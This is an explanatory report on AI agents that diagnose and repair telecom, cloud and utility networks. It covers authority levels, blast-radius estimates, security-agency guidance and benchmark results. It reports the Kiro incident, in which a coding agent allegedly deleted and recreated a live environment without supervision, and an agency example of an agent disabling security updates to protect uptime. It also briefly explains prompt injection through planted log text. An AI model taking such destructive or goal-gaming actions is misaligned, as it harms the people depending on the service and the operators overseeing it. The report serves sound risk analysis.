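# AI agents that repair critical networks: how their recommendations are corrupted and how to limit the damage

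## How an agent diagnoses and repairs a network

An operational agent is a system built on a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude). It reads data about a network or IT system, uses tools over several steps, and recommends or executes changes. Cloud and telecom companies use such agents to find and fix faults, and power and water utilities have to decide whether to do the same. A remediation is a change meant to fix a fault, such as rerouting traffic, editing a device's settings, or replacing a software version.

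A repair can end an outage in minutes, but it can also cause one if the agent chooses the wrong fix. The agent may choose wrongly because it makes a mistake, because an outsider has planted text in the logs, or because its information about the network is false. Judging these risks requires some knowledge of what a network consists of and how an agent works on it.

### Routers, routes and settings

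A network carries data in small chunks called packets. A router is a device that receives packets and forwards each one towards its destination. A link connects two devices, and may be a fibre-optic cable, a radio hop or a line that the operator rents from a telephone company. No router has a link to every destination, so each one keeps a table of routes. Each route specifies which link to use for packets going to a particular range of addresses. Neighbouring routers tell each other which addresses they can reach, so when a link fails they can often switch to another path on their own within seconds, if one exists and the settings allow it.

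Those settings make up the device configuration, which lists the device's addresses, the links it should use, the routes it should prefer and the traffic it should accept. A firewall rule is a setting that allows or blocks traffic according to its source, destination and type. A utility can use one to let only its control centre reach a pumping station, but a mistake in the rule can shut the control centre out.

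Network configurations are long, and each manufacturer has its own notation. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, estimated that a simple switch (a device that joins the machines at one site) has more than 150 settings, and that a modest network of eight switches has over 1,000. In one of their examples, an operator wants traffic to use links tagged red and avoid links tagged blue. The configuration for a Juniper router contains the lines "include red" and "exclude blue", while the Cisco version uses two hexadecimal numbers, 0x08 and 0x0A. The two makers also treat a list of permitted tags differently. On Juniper equipment a link qualifies if it carries any of the tags, while on Cisco equipment it must carry all of them. An engineer who carries a rule over from one to the other can end up with a configuration that the device accepts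 but that sends traffic the wrong way.

### What the agent reads

Telemetry is the data a system records about itself. It includes measurements, such as the errors per minute on a link or the load on a processor, and logs, which are lines of text that software writes when something happens. It also includes request records, which trace one customer's request through every program that handled it. Topology data records which devices exist, how they connect, and which links and routes are working.

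An agent usually gets telemetry by querying the monitoring systems the operator already has. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells an agent called Ops Agent (DevOps Agent until late 2026). It queries AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, and outside products such as Datadog and Splunk, along with the code repositories and release systems that show what changed and when. It also discovers the customer's applications and the resources under them, and builds its own topology map, which it updates continuously. On a telecom or utility network, the topology may instead come from an inventory that engineers maintain, or from a controller, a program that manages many routers from one place.

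Topology data is further from raw observation than an error count is. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, sort what a network control system can know into layers. The lowest layer is raw measurements and logs. The next is a structured view of the network's state, which includes topology, alarms and current traffic. Above that are models that predict what a change would do, and then outside material such as documentation and records of past incidents. A topology map has to be assembled, so it can be out of date even when every measurement is right. Lin and colleagues point out that a minor change to the network can make an earlier description of it obsolete, and their design fetches the current network state for each query.

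### One incident, from alert to fix

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these agents, gives an everyday example. Shortly after a routine software release, an online service's response time rises above the limit set by its operator.

That sets off an alarm, which activates the agent. According to AWS's customer guide *Working with DevOps Agent*, an incident ticket or a manual request can also activate it.

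The agent's language model can only read and write text, so the software around it does everything else. The software gives the model the alert and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one, such as a search of the last two hours' changes. The software runs the search, appends the result to the text, and has the model continue from there, which completes one round. Log lines therefore end up in the same text as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider plants text in material the model reads so that the model acts on it.

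In the first round of this incident, the agent retrieves the recent changes to the slow service and the name of the team that owns it. Suppose it finds the release, made 20 minutes before the alarm. The timing suggests that the release is at fault but doesn't prove it, since a large company may release software many times a day. In the next rounds, the agent has to distinguish between rival explanations, using what Bilal and colleagues call discriminating queries. If the release is at fault, machines still running the old version should be as fast as ever. If the cause is an overloaded database, other services that use it should be slow too. The agent asks for the service's response times by software version, and then for the response times of those other services. The old version is fast and the other services are normal, so the agent concludes that the release is at fault. It can now propose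 switching off the new feature or moving traffic to the machines running the old version.

The agent produces a plan for an engineer to read. AWS's agent posts its findings to the team's chat channel. According to AWS, the plan includes the repair steps, the criteria for judging success, and a rollback procedure for returning the devices to their last known good state.

An engineer or another program can carry out such a plan. AWS has published a design in which a chain of small programs passes the first agent's finished plan to a second agent, Kiro CLI, which writes code and runs unattended. Kiro edits the files that define the infrastructure or the application and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the edit into the shared code. Automatic checks limit how many files it may change and block changes to some files. A developer reviews the pull request, and if they approve it,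 the usual release system applies the change. Kiro works from the first agent's plan without investigating the incident again, so it can turn a wrong diagnosis into tidy, valid code.

### Recommending and executing

An agent executes a change when its output alters the network directly, and recommends one when a person or another system must act on the output first. The same model can do either with the same diagnosis, depending on which tools the surrounding software will run for it. Some tools only read data, while others write, which can mean restarting a machine or replacing a configuration. Bilal and colleagues further divide writing into drafting a change and applying it, so a system may prepare a complete configuration edit without being able to apply it.

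Microsoft offers both arrangements in its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after systems in Microsoft's cloud. In Review mode, the agent might report that an application is slow because its memory is nearly full, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and show buttons to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and then reports the restart. Review mode requires approval only for commands that change the infrastructure. In both modes, the agent can run read-only commands, send emails and post messages without approval.

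Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, and a new agent starts in that mode. However, incident response plans, which govern what happens when an alert arrives, have their own setting, and its default is Autonomous. The agent-wide setting applies only where a plan has none. Anyone judging a deployment should therefore ask for the mode of each plan, because a plan can run autonomously even when the agent is in Review mode.

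AWS is stricter about approval. Its agent proposes an exact operation, names the resource it would change, lists the steps to undo it, and runs nothing until a person approves. A hands-on test in August 2026, Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, confirmed that every write operation needed a new approval.

Sources use the phrase "closed loop" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for automation in which the monitored outcome of one action can trigger the next corrective action. Bilal and colleagues use it similarly, for a controller that keeps submitting changes and verifying the results. AWS applies it to its pipeline from alarm to deployed fix, although a developer has to approve each fix. A buyer therefore has to find out whether a supplier's "closed loop" agent acts alone or waits for approval.

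### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health, the economy or national security. Almost every government includes electricity, water and telecommunications. Large cloud services increasingly qualify too, because hospitals, banks and public offices depend on them.

Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Most office IT failures waste time or money, as when a mail server restarts at the wrong moment and some mail arrives late. An OT failure can cause physical damage, which software can't undo the way it can restore a lost file from a copy. For example, if a pump's controller restarts at the wrong moment, the pump may stop, and then a tank overflows and floods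 a building, or the pressure drops across a district.

OT equipment is also old. A utility may keep a controller in service for 20 years or more, so many devices in use predate current security practice. Some accept commands from any machine that can reach them over the network, and many can't run modern monitoring software, so an agent has less telemetry to read. The plant around them often runs day and night, so engineers may plan a restart weeks ahead.

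This rules out many of an agent's usual repairs. AWS lists rolling back a recent code change, raising a limit on traffic, and adding capacity as typical remediations for its own agent. These work well in a cloud, where a command can start a spare machine and a restart takes a minute, but no command can create a spare pump at a pumping station. An agent that repairs a utility's communications network works between these two cases, because the routers and links are ordinary IT equipment but the packets they carry include sensor readings and commands to valves. If those packets stop, many stations can run for a while under local control, but the control centre can no longer see or correct them.

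### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Most network agents still advise rather than act. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026), a November trade report, says that network teams follow a rule of "trust, but verify", and that autonomous systems are gaining ground as networks become more complex. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), which covers business more widely, reports that most companies have a person review an agent's critical decisions and that many users complain this defeats the purpose of automation.

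Telecom companies describe autonomy as something to reach in stages. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange describes a path in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries, and eventually coordinates operations across parts of the network. Ensarguet says the operator must earn trust and prove business value at every step, and not treat autonomy as the goal. *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) reports that Cisco, which makes network equipment, also puts trust first and considers human validation part of it.

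Surveys differ on how much the people who run networks trust AI. In a Cisco survey of 1,000 IT professionals, 80% accepted an autonomous role for AI in network operations, according to *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026). Cisco has a commercial interest in that result because it sells products to customers who want AI in this role. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates reported in *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026) that only a small percentage fully trust the AI tools that manage their networks. Both findings can be true because "an autonomous role" covers minor tasks as well as critical ones. A person may be happy for an agent to restart a test server unasked and still not trust it with a core router.

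Cloud suppliers have gone further. In the spring AWS made its agent generally available in six regions, charging for each second it works (InfoQ, 2026). Many developers in an online discussion objected that nobody had settled who is accountable for what the agent does. In November AWS extended the agent to a cloud region reserved for US government work. In early December the start-up NeuBird AI launched a product in which an agent acts as incident commander, directing the response to an outage and calling in people when human judgement is needed.

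These companies all describe cloud, office or telecom networks, and none describes an agent that is allowed to change settings on OT equipment. Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature through August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run in a closed loop. *AI Adoption in Networking*, from the telecom research firm TeleGeography, advises read-only access for a first deployment on a company's own network data.

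### The case for letting an agent do it

The main argument for using agents is speed. When an alarm goes off at 2 a.m., an engineer has to wake up, compare measurements from several systems, find the cause, write a fix and deploy it, which AWS says routinely takes hours. AWS reports that customers and partners who tried its agent before general release saw up to 75% shorter repair times and 80% faster investigations, and that the agent found the right root cause in 94% of cases. These are a seller's figures, and "up to" marks only the best result. AWS doesn't say how many incidents it counted or how it made the comparison. Even if the 94% figure is accurate, the agent gets about one diagnosis in seventeen wrong.

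How much an agent helps an operator depends on what takes up the time during an outage. An agent shortens the search for the cause and, if it is allowed to run commands, the wait for someone to type the fix. It does not speed up the repair of a severed cable, where a crew spends most of the outage driving to the site and splicing fibre.

Operators also have too much to read. Venkat Ramakrishnan, the president of NeuBird AI, told Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day while their teams stayed the same size or shrank. One customer kept a chat channel of 900 people just to sort incidents. He also said that a very large technology company used to need a week to roll out a security patch, and that an agent can cut this to seconds. Ramakrishnan was launching a product, and the interview took place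 at an AWS conference that pays the broadcaster as a media partner. His complaint about volume is still easy to believe. Bilal and colleagues, who were not launching a product, also write that telemetry, tickets and manuals have grown faster than the teams who maintain them.

A language model suits this work because so much of the useful information is prose. The reason for a link's odd setting may be in an old work order or a shift handover note, which a conventional monitoring program can't use. Older programs that trace a fault through a map of service dependencies are still cheaper to run, and their reasoning is easier to inspect, so Bilal and colleagues want agents to complement them rather than replace them.

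The other argument for automation is that people make mistakes. Lin and colleagues call network management error-prone even for experienced operators, which is unsurprising when eight switches can have over 1,000 settings. Advocates of automation often add that human configuration errors cause a large share of outages. Lin and colleagues don't estimate that share, and any estimate depends on what counts as a configuration error. A mistyped firewall rule clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a correct change that exposes an old software bug does. An operator can get a more useful figure from its own incident records by counting the outages that began during or soon after a change and reading what went wrong in each.

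Even a high share would not show that using an agent reduces outages. A repair is itself a change to the network, often made in a hurry and with incomplete information, so an agent reduces outages only if its mistakes are rarer or less harmful than the engineers'.

### An example network

The worked examples use an invented network. A utility has 40 remote sites, each with an active link to core router A, which normally carries the site's traffic, and a standby link to core router B in case the active link fails. One morning router A begins to report rising errors, and the engineer on duty asks the agent for a fix.

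## What a wrong change can damage, and how much authority to grant

An operator first has to decide which changes an agent may make by itself, which it may only propose, and which it should have no part in. The decision depends on each change's blast radius, the engineering term for the number and importance of the services a change can disrupt if it is wrong.

### Estimating a blast radius

A plan to move traffic from one router to another disrupts nothing if it works, so the estimate has to assume that it fails. Five questions cover most of what an operator needs to know about the failure:

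- Which services would stop or get worse?
- Who depends on them, and what for?
- How long would it take to restore them?
- Can anyone undo the change, and from where?
- Does the change affect physical equipment?

In the example network, an agent that sees the errors on router A might suggest any of three fixes.

| If the fix goes wrong | Move one site to router B | Move all 40 sites to router B | Replace the software on router A |
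|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Control centre loses contact with one site | Control centre loses contact with up to 40 sites | Control centre loses contact with every site whose standby link also fails |
| People | One district | The whole supply area | Depends on which standby links fail |
| Time to restore | Minutes, or one site visit | Minutes, or days of site visits | Hours, or longer if the router won't start |
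| Undoing it | Move the site back | Move the sites back, if the centre can still reach them | Reinstall the old version, if a copy exists |
| Physical equipment | One site's pumps run on local control | Every site's pumps run on local control | Pumps at the lost sites run on local control |

The time it takes to restore sites can matter more than the number cut off. Suppose a bad change cuts off all 40. If the engineer can undo it from the control centre in ten minutes, the utility loses about 7 site-hours of contact (40 sites for a sixth of an hour each). But if the change also cut the path that carries the command to undo it, a crew has to visit every site. With two crews and three hours per visit, the last site comes back after 60 hours and the utility loses 1,260 site-hours in total, nearly 190 times as much.

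A count of site-hours doesn't reflect how important each site is. A site that supplies a hospital counts the same as one that tops up a reservoir holding two days of water, so before counting, the operator should list by name the services that can't stop.

Bilal and colleagues suggest a simple score for comparing changes:

Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)

Blast is the potential impact. Novelty is how much the change differs from ones known to be safe. Coverage is how thoroughly the available tests exercise the settings the change touches, and an untested change scores higher. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ, and a threshold above which the agent may not act alone.

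This example scales every term from 0 to 1 and uses invented weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Moving one of 40 sites might have a blast of 0.025, a novelty of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.9, for a score of about 0.06. Moving all 40 might have a blast of 1, a novelty of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.6, for a score of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent could make the small move but not the large one.

Because the score adds its terms together, however, a familiar and well-tested change can score low even when its failure would be a disaster. A separate hard limit on blast avoids this problem. Bilal and colleagues include one among their example rules for cloud services, which caps the number of users an action may affect. The score also depends on someone having recorded the impact correctly.

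### Kiro and the AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* credits the story to the Financial Times, which relied on four unnamed people. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays the newspaper's account, in which Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the machines, settings and data that one running copy of a service needs) and a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable" (also quoted in The Stack).

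Amazon publicly rejected this account. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. The Decoder adds that the region was one of two in mainland China, and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

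Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, it told Reuters more narrowly that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in a system that customers never see, but Amazon has published too little for outsiders to tell. In its public statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it said only that the interruption was brief, not how long it lasted.

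The two explanations suggest different safeguards. If the Financial Times is right, the mistake was letting an agent choose a destructive fix unsupervised. The remedy is to require approval for any deletion, however confident the agent is, or to give it no tool that deletes. If Amazon is right, the mistake was a role with too many permissions, and the remedy is to give each agent its own account that can do only what its task requires. An operator can adopt both safeguards without deciding which explanation is correct. Under either one, the deletion would have failed if Kiro's account had lacked permission to delete a live environment.

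Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access, which puts a second person between the change and the live system. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as an engineer's.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But most engineers would hesitate to delete a live service to fix a fault in it, and a company that gives its staff wider permissions than they need is relying on that hesitation. It has no good reason to expect an agent that inherits those permissions to hesitate too.

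### The Optus emergency-call failure

The failure at Optus, an Australian telecom company, involved no AI agent and did far more harm. On 18 September 2025 its contractor Nokia was upgrading the software on 18 firewalls. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an incident analyst's reading of the independent review that the Optus board commissioned from Kerry Schott, the first fifteen upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall so it would carry no traffic during the work, but the procedure had no step for rerouting that traffic. Ordinary calls switched to another path automatically, but calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, did not.

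The Optus triple-zero outage lasted almost 14 hours. RNZ (2025) reports that the review counted 605 callers, and about 75% of the emergency calls failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two deaths related to calls that didn't connect.

Before the upgrade, the paperwork indicated a small blast radius. The change was rated "no impact", and the asset inventory listed the firewall as "low risk". Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure and didn't notice the missing step. The upgrade would probably have passed under a score like the one above too, because its recorded impact was nil and fifteen similar upgrades had just succeeded. An agent that took its risk ratings from the same inventory would have started with the same wrong rating.

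Surfing Complexity criticises the review for attributing the failure to carelessness. The engineer correctly followed the chosen, peer-reviewed procedure, and isolated the firewall as a precaution because of doubts about it. Earlier upgrades of this type of firewall had involved no isolation. The review doesn't explain why the wrong ratings seemed right to the people who made them. That explanation would help an operator preparing an inventory for an agent, because the agent will read every rating and can't ask the engineer who set it years ago.

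Fallbacks also protected Optus less than it might have expected. When a phone loses its home network, it is supposed to try another one for an emergency call. This worked for only 66 of the 605 numbers, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra, which handles Triple Zero calls, saw nothing unusual on its dashboards, since 66 extra calls over 14 hours don't stand out. Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure. Two alerts went off during the upgrade, but the Nokia engineers assumed the upgrade had falsely triggered theirs.

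Even afterwards, Optus misjudged the damage. Australia's federal communications department, DITRDCSA, learned of a problem at 2:45 p.m. that day. Seven minutes later, Optus reported that it had resolved the matter and that up to 10 calls might have been affected. The department learned at about 3:30 p.m. the next day that about 450 calls had failed in all.

In July 2026 the Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to connect and carry emergency calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023.

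Kiro reportedly deleted a whole environment, and Amazon says that no customers inquired about it. At Optus, people carried out a routine upgrade and hundreds of emergency calls failed. The harm differed because different services depended on the equipment. An operator should therefore estimate how much damage a change could do to each service, and test each critical service's fallback separately, because a change to one firewall can block emergency calls while ordinary calls still work.

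### Four levels of authority

Once an operator knows what a change can damage, it can decide what the agent may do. Bilal and colleagues distinguish four levels of agent: copilots, analysts, planner–executors and closed-loop controllers.

| Level | What the agent may do | What it must produce | What protects the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search, summarise and suggest queries | Observations with their sources and age | The agent has no tool that proposes or makes changes |
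| Diagnosing | Also run diagnostic queries and test explanations | Rival explanations, with the evidence for and against each | A person takes over when the cause remains uncertain |
| Proposing with limited execution | Also draft changes, and apply some through approved tools | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate and a way to undo it | Checks outside the agent, approvals and staged rollout |
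| Closed loop | Make changes continuously within a narrow range | Constant monitoring data, the trigger for each action and proof of recovery | Strict limits, automatic rollback and regular audits |

Giving an agent a low level of authority limits what it does, but not what people do on its advice. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said publicly that its systems had allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026). An internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the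 document. Even by Amazon's account, an agent that only gave advice contributed to an outage, and no barrier in the network kept the mistake small. Limits on blast radius therefore have to apply to engineers' changes too.

### The contract for each level

Permission to use a tool is only one of the things an operator has to specify. Bilal and colleagues propose that each level come with an operational assurance contract, which they write as:

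C = (T, R, G, U, B)

T is the set of tools, divided into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. R is the evidence the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. G is the set of gates, which are checks that every executed change must pass and that the agent can't skip. U covers how to roll out a change, how to reverse it, and what records to keep. B sets budgets for time, tool calls, uncertainty and risk. An agent meets its contract on a given incident only if it collects all the required evidence, stays within every budget, executes only changes that pass the gates, and follows the rules on rollout and records.

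For the example network, a contract that allows limited execution might read as follows.

- **Tools:** The agent may read all telemetry and topology data and draft any router change. It may execute only one kind of change, which is to move a single site between its active and standby links.
- **Evidence:** It needs error counts less than five minutes old from both router A and the site's own router, and a successful test of the standby link.
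- **Gates:** A separate program confirms that every site will keep a working path to the control centre. If the program can't run, the change doesn't happen.
- **Rollout and audit:** The agent moves one site, waits ten minutes, and moves it back if the control centre loses contact. A log that the agent can't edit records every query and command.
- **Budgets:** After 30 tool calls, 15 minutes or three moved sites in a day, the agent stops and calls the engineer.

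These limits are invented, and a real operator would set them from its own incident records. Writing them down is useful even before anyone chooses a product, because it shows what is still undecided. Under either account of the Kiro incident, the agent had too wide a set of tools and could delete things without passing a gate.

Bilal and colleagues offer the contract as a template for design and reporting, and nobody has validated it yet. They note that its equations don't mean anyone has built or tested every part at every level. A gate protects only the properties someone has modelled. If the topology data is stale, a change can pass every check and still cut off a site.

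### Evidence thins as authority grows

Bilal and colleagues asked whether agents receive more authority than their assurance justifies. Of the 185 works in their evidence base, only 28 directly evaluated language models on network or IT operations, and only 13 of those evaluated a working operational system. One of the 13 systems was read-only, seven diagnosed faults, and five could propose changes or execute limited ones. None of the 13 ran a broad closed loop with independent assurance.

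Five of the seven diagnosing systems worked with production data or real incidents, but only one of the five systems at the next level came from an operational case. Researchers tested the other four in controlled settings such as sandboxes. No study followed a change from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback, and none had an independent assessment of whether rollback worked.

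Thirteen systems are too few to support a failure rate, and the survey can't count what companies haven't published. Its five authors also screened the literature without an independent second check. Some suppliers may well have better evidence than they publish. A supplier that sells an autonomous mode has to have tested it somehow, so a buyer can ask for the results, including how often rollback failed, to avoid running the first serious test on its own network.

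### What the security agencies advise

In May 2026 government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to increase an agent's independence in steps, reduce it after failures, and consider whether ordinary automation, or dropping the task, would carry less risk.

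Under the guidance, organisations should classify each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is close to the blast radius questions above. Actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, need a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. In one of the guidance's examples, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts, which serves the goal as written but leaves the system open to attack.

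Taken literally, "low-risk tasks only" would keep an agent from executing most repairs to a utility's core network. It doesn't make clear whether the agent may read everything. A network map is sensitive because it would show an attacker what to target. The agencies' earlier guidance on physical systems lists network diagrams and asset inventories among the data most valuable to adversaries. Even a read-only agent creates another place to steal the map from if it sends the whole map to an outside supplier.

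That earlier guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cyber security agency, published in December 2025 with partners from six other countries. It is stricter about language models. Because these models can produce plausible but false answers, the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. Safety here means physical safety, such as keeping a dam or a water treatment plant from harming people.

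CISA and its partners also want operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Every process that uses AI needs a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to practice running the plant without AI, since they lose the skill if the AI always runs it.

In their guidance, the agencies also prefer a "push-based" design for supplying an agent with data, in which the OT network sends selected data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. They observe that language models typically run on exported data in the business networks above the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. In the example network, the pumping stations would send out copies of their readings for the agent to query. An attacker who took over the agent would then have no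 ready-made route to the pumps.

Neither document is binding. Both rest on expert judgement and invented scenarios, and neither compares outage rates with and without an agent. Their caution is still consistent with the published evidence, because the systems with the best evidence behind them only read and diagnose.

### EU rules for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act will turn some of this advice into law. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses listed here, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

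From then on, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it log events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

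Whether a network repair agent counts as a safety component depends on its task. An agent that summarises logs for an engineer probably doesn't, while one that can cut off the monitoring of a pumping station might. An operator in the EU should get a legal opinion on this before signing a contract that runs past 2027. Other laws already apply, with or without an agent, as the case against Optus over emergency calls shows.

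### The cost of waiting

The agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. But when a network is down, slow repair is also dangerous. At Optus, emergency calls kept failing for almost 14 hours, largely because nobody understood what the alerts meant.

Much of that time went on noticing the problem, and an agent can help with that without permission to change anything. An agent with read access might have connected the two alerts to the upgrade and looked up the failure rate of emergency calls in the affected states, if Optus kept those figures by state. Reading and diagnosis can therefore save time without increasing the damage that any command could do.

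Giving the agent permission to execute a fix also saves the time an engineer would take to approve it. Whether this is worth the risk depends mainly on how easily someone can reverse a wrong fix. If all 40 sites in the example network have lost contact with the control centre, waiting 15 minutes for approval adds 10 site-hours of lost contact. An agent that acts at once will sometimes act on a wrong diagnosis, which happens in about one in seventeen incidents by AWS's own figures.

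If the engineer can reverse a wrong fix in ten minutes, each wrong fix adds about 7 site-hours, or an average of 0.4 per incident across all incidents. Waiting for approval then adds far more site-hours than it saves. If a wrong fix means visiting every site, each one adds 1,260 site-hours, or an average of 74 per incident, so a 15-minute wait for approval is worth the delay.

The engineer won't catch every mistake, however. If they catch half, approval saves 37 site-hours on average. But if they need an hour to wake up, log in and read the plan, the delay loses 40 site-hours, so approval no longer helps, even for the dangerous fix. The calculation is rough because it counts every wrong diagnosis as a harmful fix and uses a seller's figure for the error rate. It does show that an approval step is worth little unless someone is ready to answer quickly and understands what they are approving.

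For the example network, this suggests giving the agent different levels of authority for different changes. The agent can read and diagnose across the communications network. It can move a single site to a tested standby link by itself, since the move affects only that site and the agent can reverse it. For moving all 40 sites or replacing the software on router A, it should prepare the full plan and wait for the engineer. It should have no access to the controllers that run the pumps, only to the exported copy of their readings.

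The utility can widen these limits later, one kind of change at a time, based on its records of how often the agent's proposals were right. It should also decide in advance which failures will lead it to narrow them again, because people will be reluctant to remove permissions after a year without trouble.

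## How often agents are wrong when nobody interferes

How much authority an agent should have depends partly on how often it recommends the wrong fix. The figure of 94% correct diagnoses comes from AWS, which sells the agent. Independent figures come from benchmarks, sets of test problems with known answers. Researchers break a simulated network or a test copy of a cloud service, give the agent the symptoms, and compare its diagnosis or repair with the fault they created. Nobody attacks the agent in the tests described here, so these are the errors to expect in ordinary use.

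### Repairing broken router configurations

*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman et al., 2026) tested agents on 231 broken networks from Cornetto, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026). The networks' layouts match real networks of 20 to 754 devices, but their configurations were generated because operators keep real ones secret.

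Each network contains between one and eight faults, drawn from 27 types. In one type, the two ends of a link are configured with different address ranges. In another, a firewall rule drops all the traffic on a link before any other rule can allow it. On average the faults change less than 1% of the configuration lines, but the worst break about half of the network's required properties, such as router A being able to reach a certain range of addresses.

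The agent had eight tools. It could list the routers, read one router's configuration, see which required properties no longer held, view the network map, edit a configuration, undo its edits, and submit the result. The eighth tool was a verifier, a program that computes where traffic would go under the proposed settings. The agent could make up to 30 tool calls per network.

Two scores measure the outcome:

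Fix score = restored ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

Regression rate = newly broken ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

For example, if a fault breaks 20 properties and the agent restores 15 of them but breaks 5 others, the fix score is 15/25, or 60%, and the regression rate is 5/25, or 20%.

Asadli and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. They published the most detail on GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI.

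| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent with 30 steps, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with 20 steps and the verifier | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with 30 steps and the verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Tools made the repairs more complete and safer. The verifier cut the damage further, though the fix score fell slightly, perhaps because the model edited more cautiously. Even then, the agent left more than half of the lost properties unrestored on average. Qwen3.5-9B broke more properties when it was allowed more steps, probably because it lost track of its earlier work.

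The regression rate is an average over properties, so it doesn't show how many repairs fixed the reported fault but broke something else. A rate of 4.4% could come from a few disastrous repairs or many slightly bad ones. Protogeros and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of repairs that restored everything and broke nothing. They gave nine models one attempt each, without tools. The best, GPT-5.2, fully succeeded in 25.5% of cases, followed by Claude 4.5 Opus at 24.3%. Opus had a lower fix score (44.2% against 57.8%) but also a lower regression rate (3.5% against 8.6%). A utility might well prefer Opus, since an unfinished repair is usually easier to tolerate than a new fault.

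Neither test gave tools to the strongest models, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

### Finding the fault in telecom and cloud systems

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on diagnosis alone. Fifteen telecom engineers turned real maintenance cases into 126 fault-finding tasks, in which agents query recorded output from Huawei, Cisco and H3C equipment. An answer counts as correct only if it names every fault and correctly identifies the device, the part of the device and the cause. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, got 47.6% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, got 34.9%. Human experts got 81% and needed 40 to 60 minutes per task.

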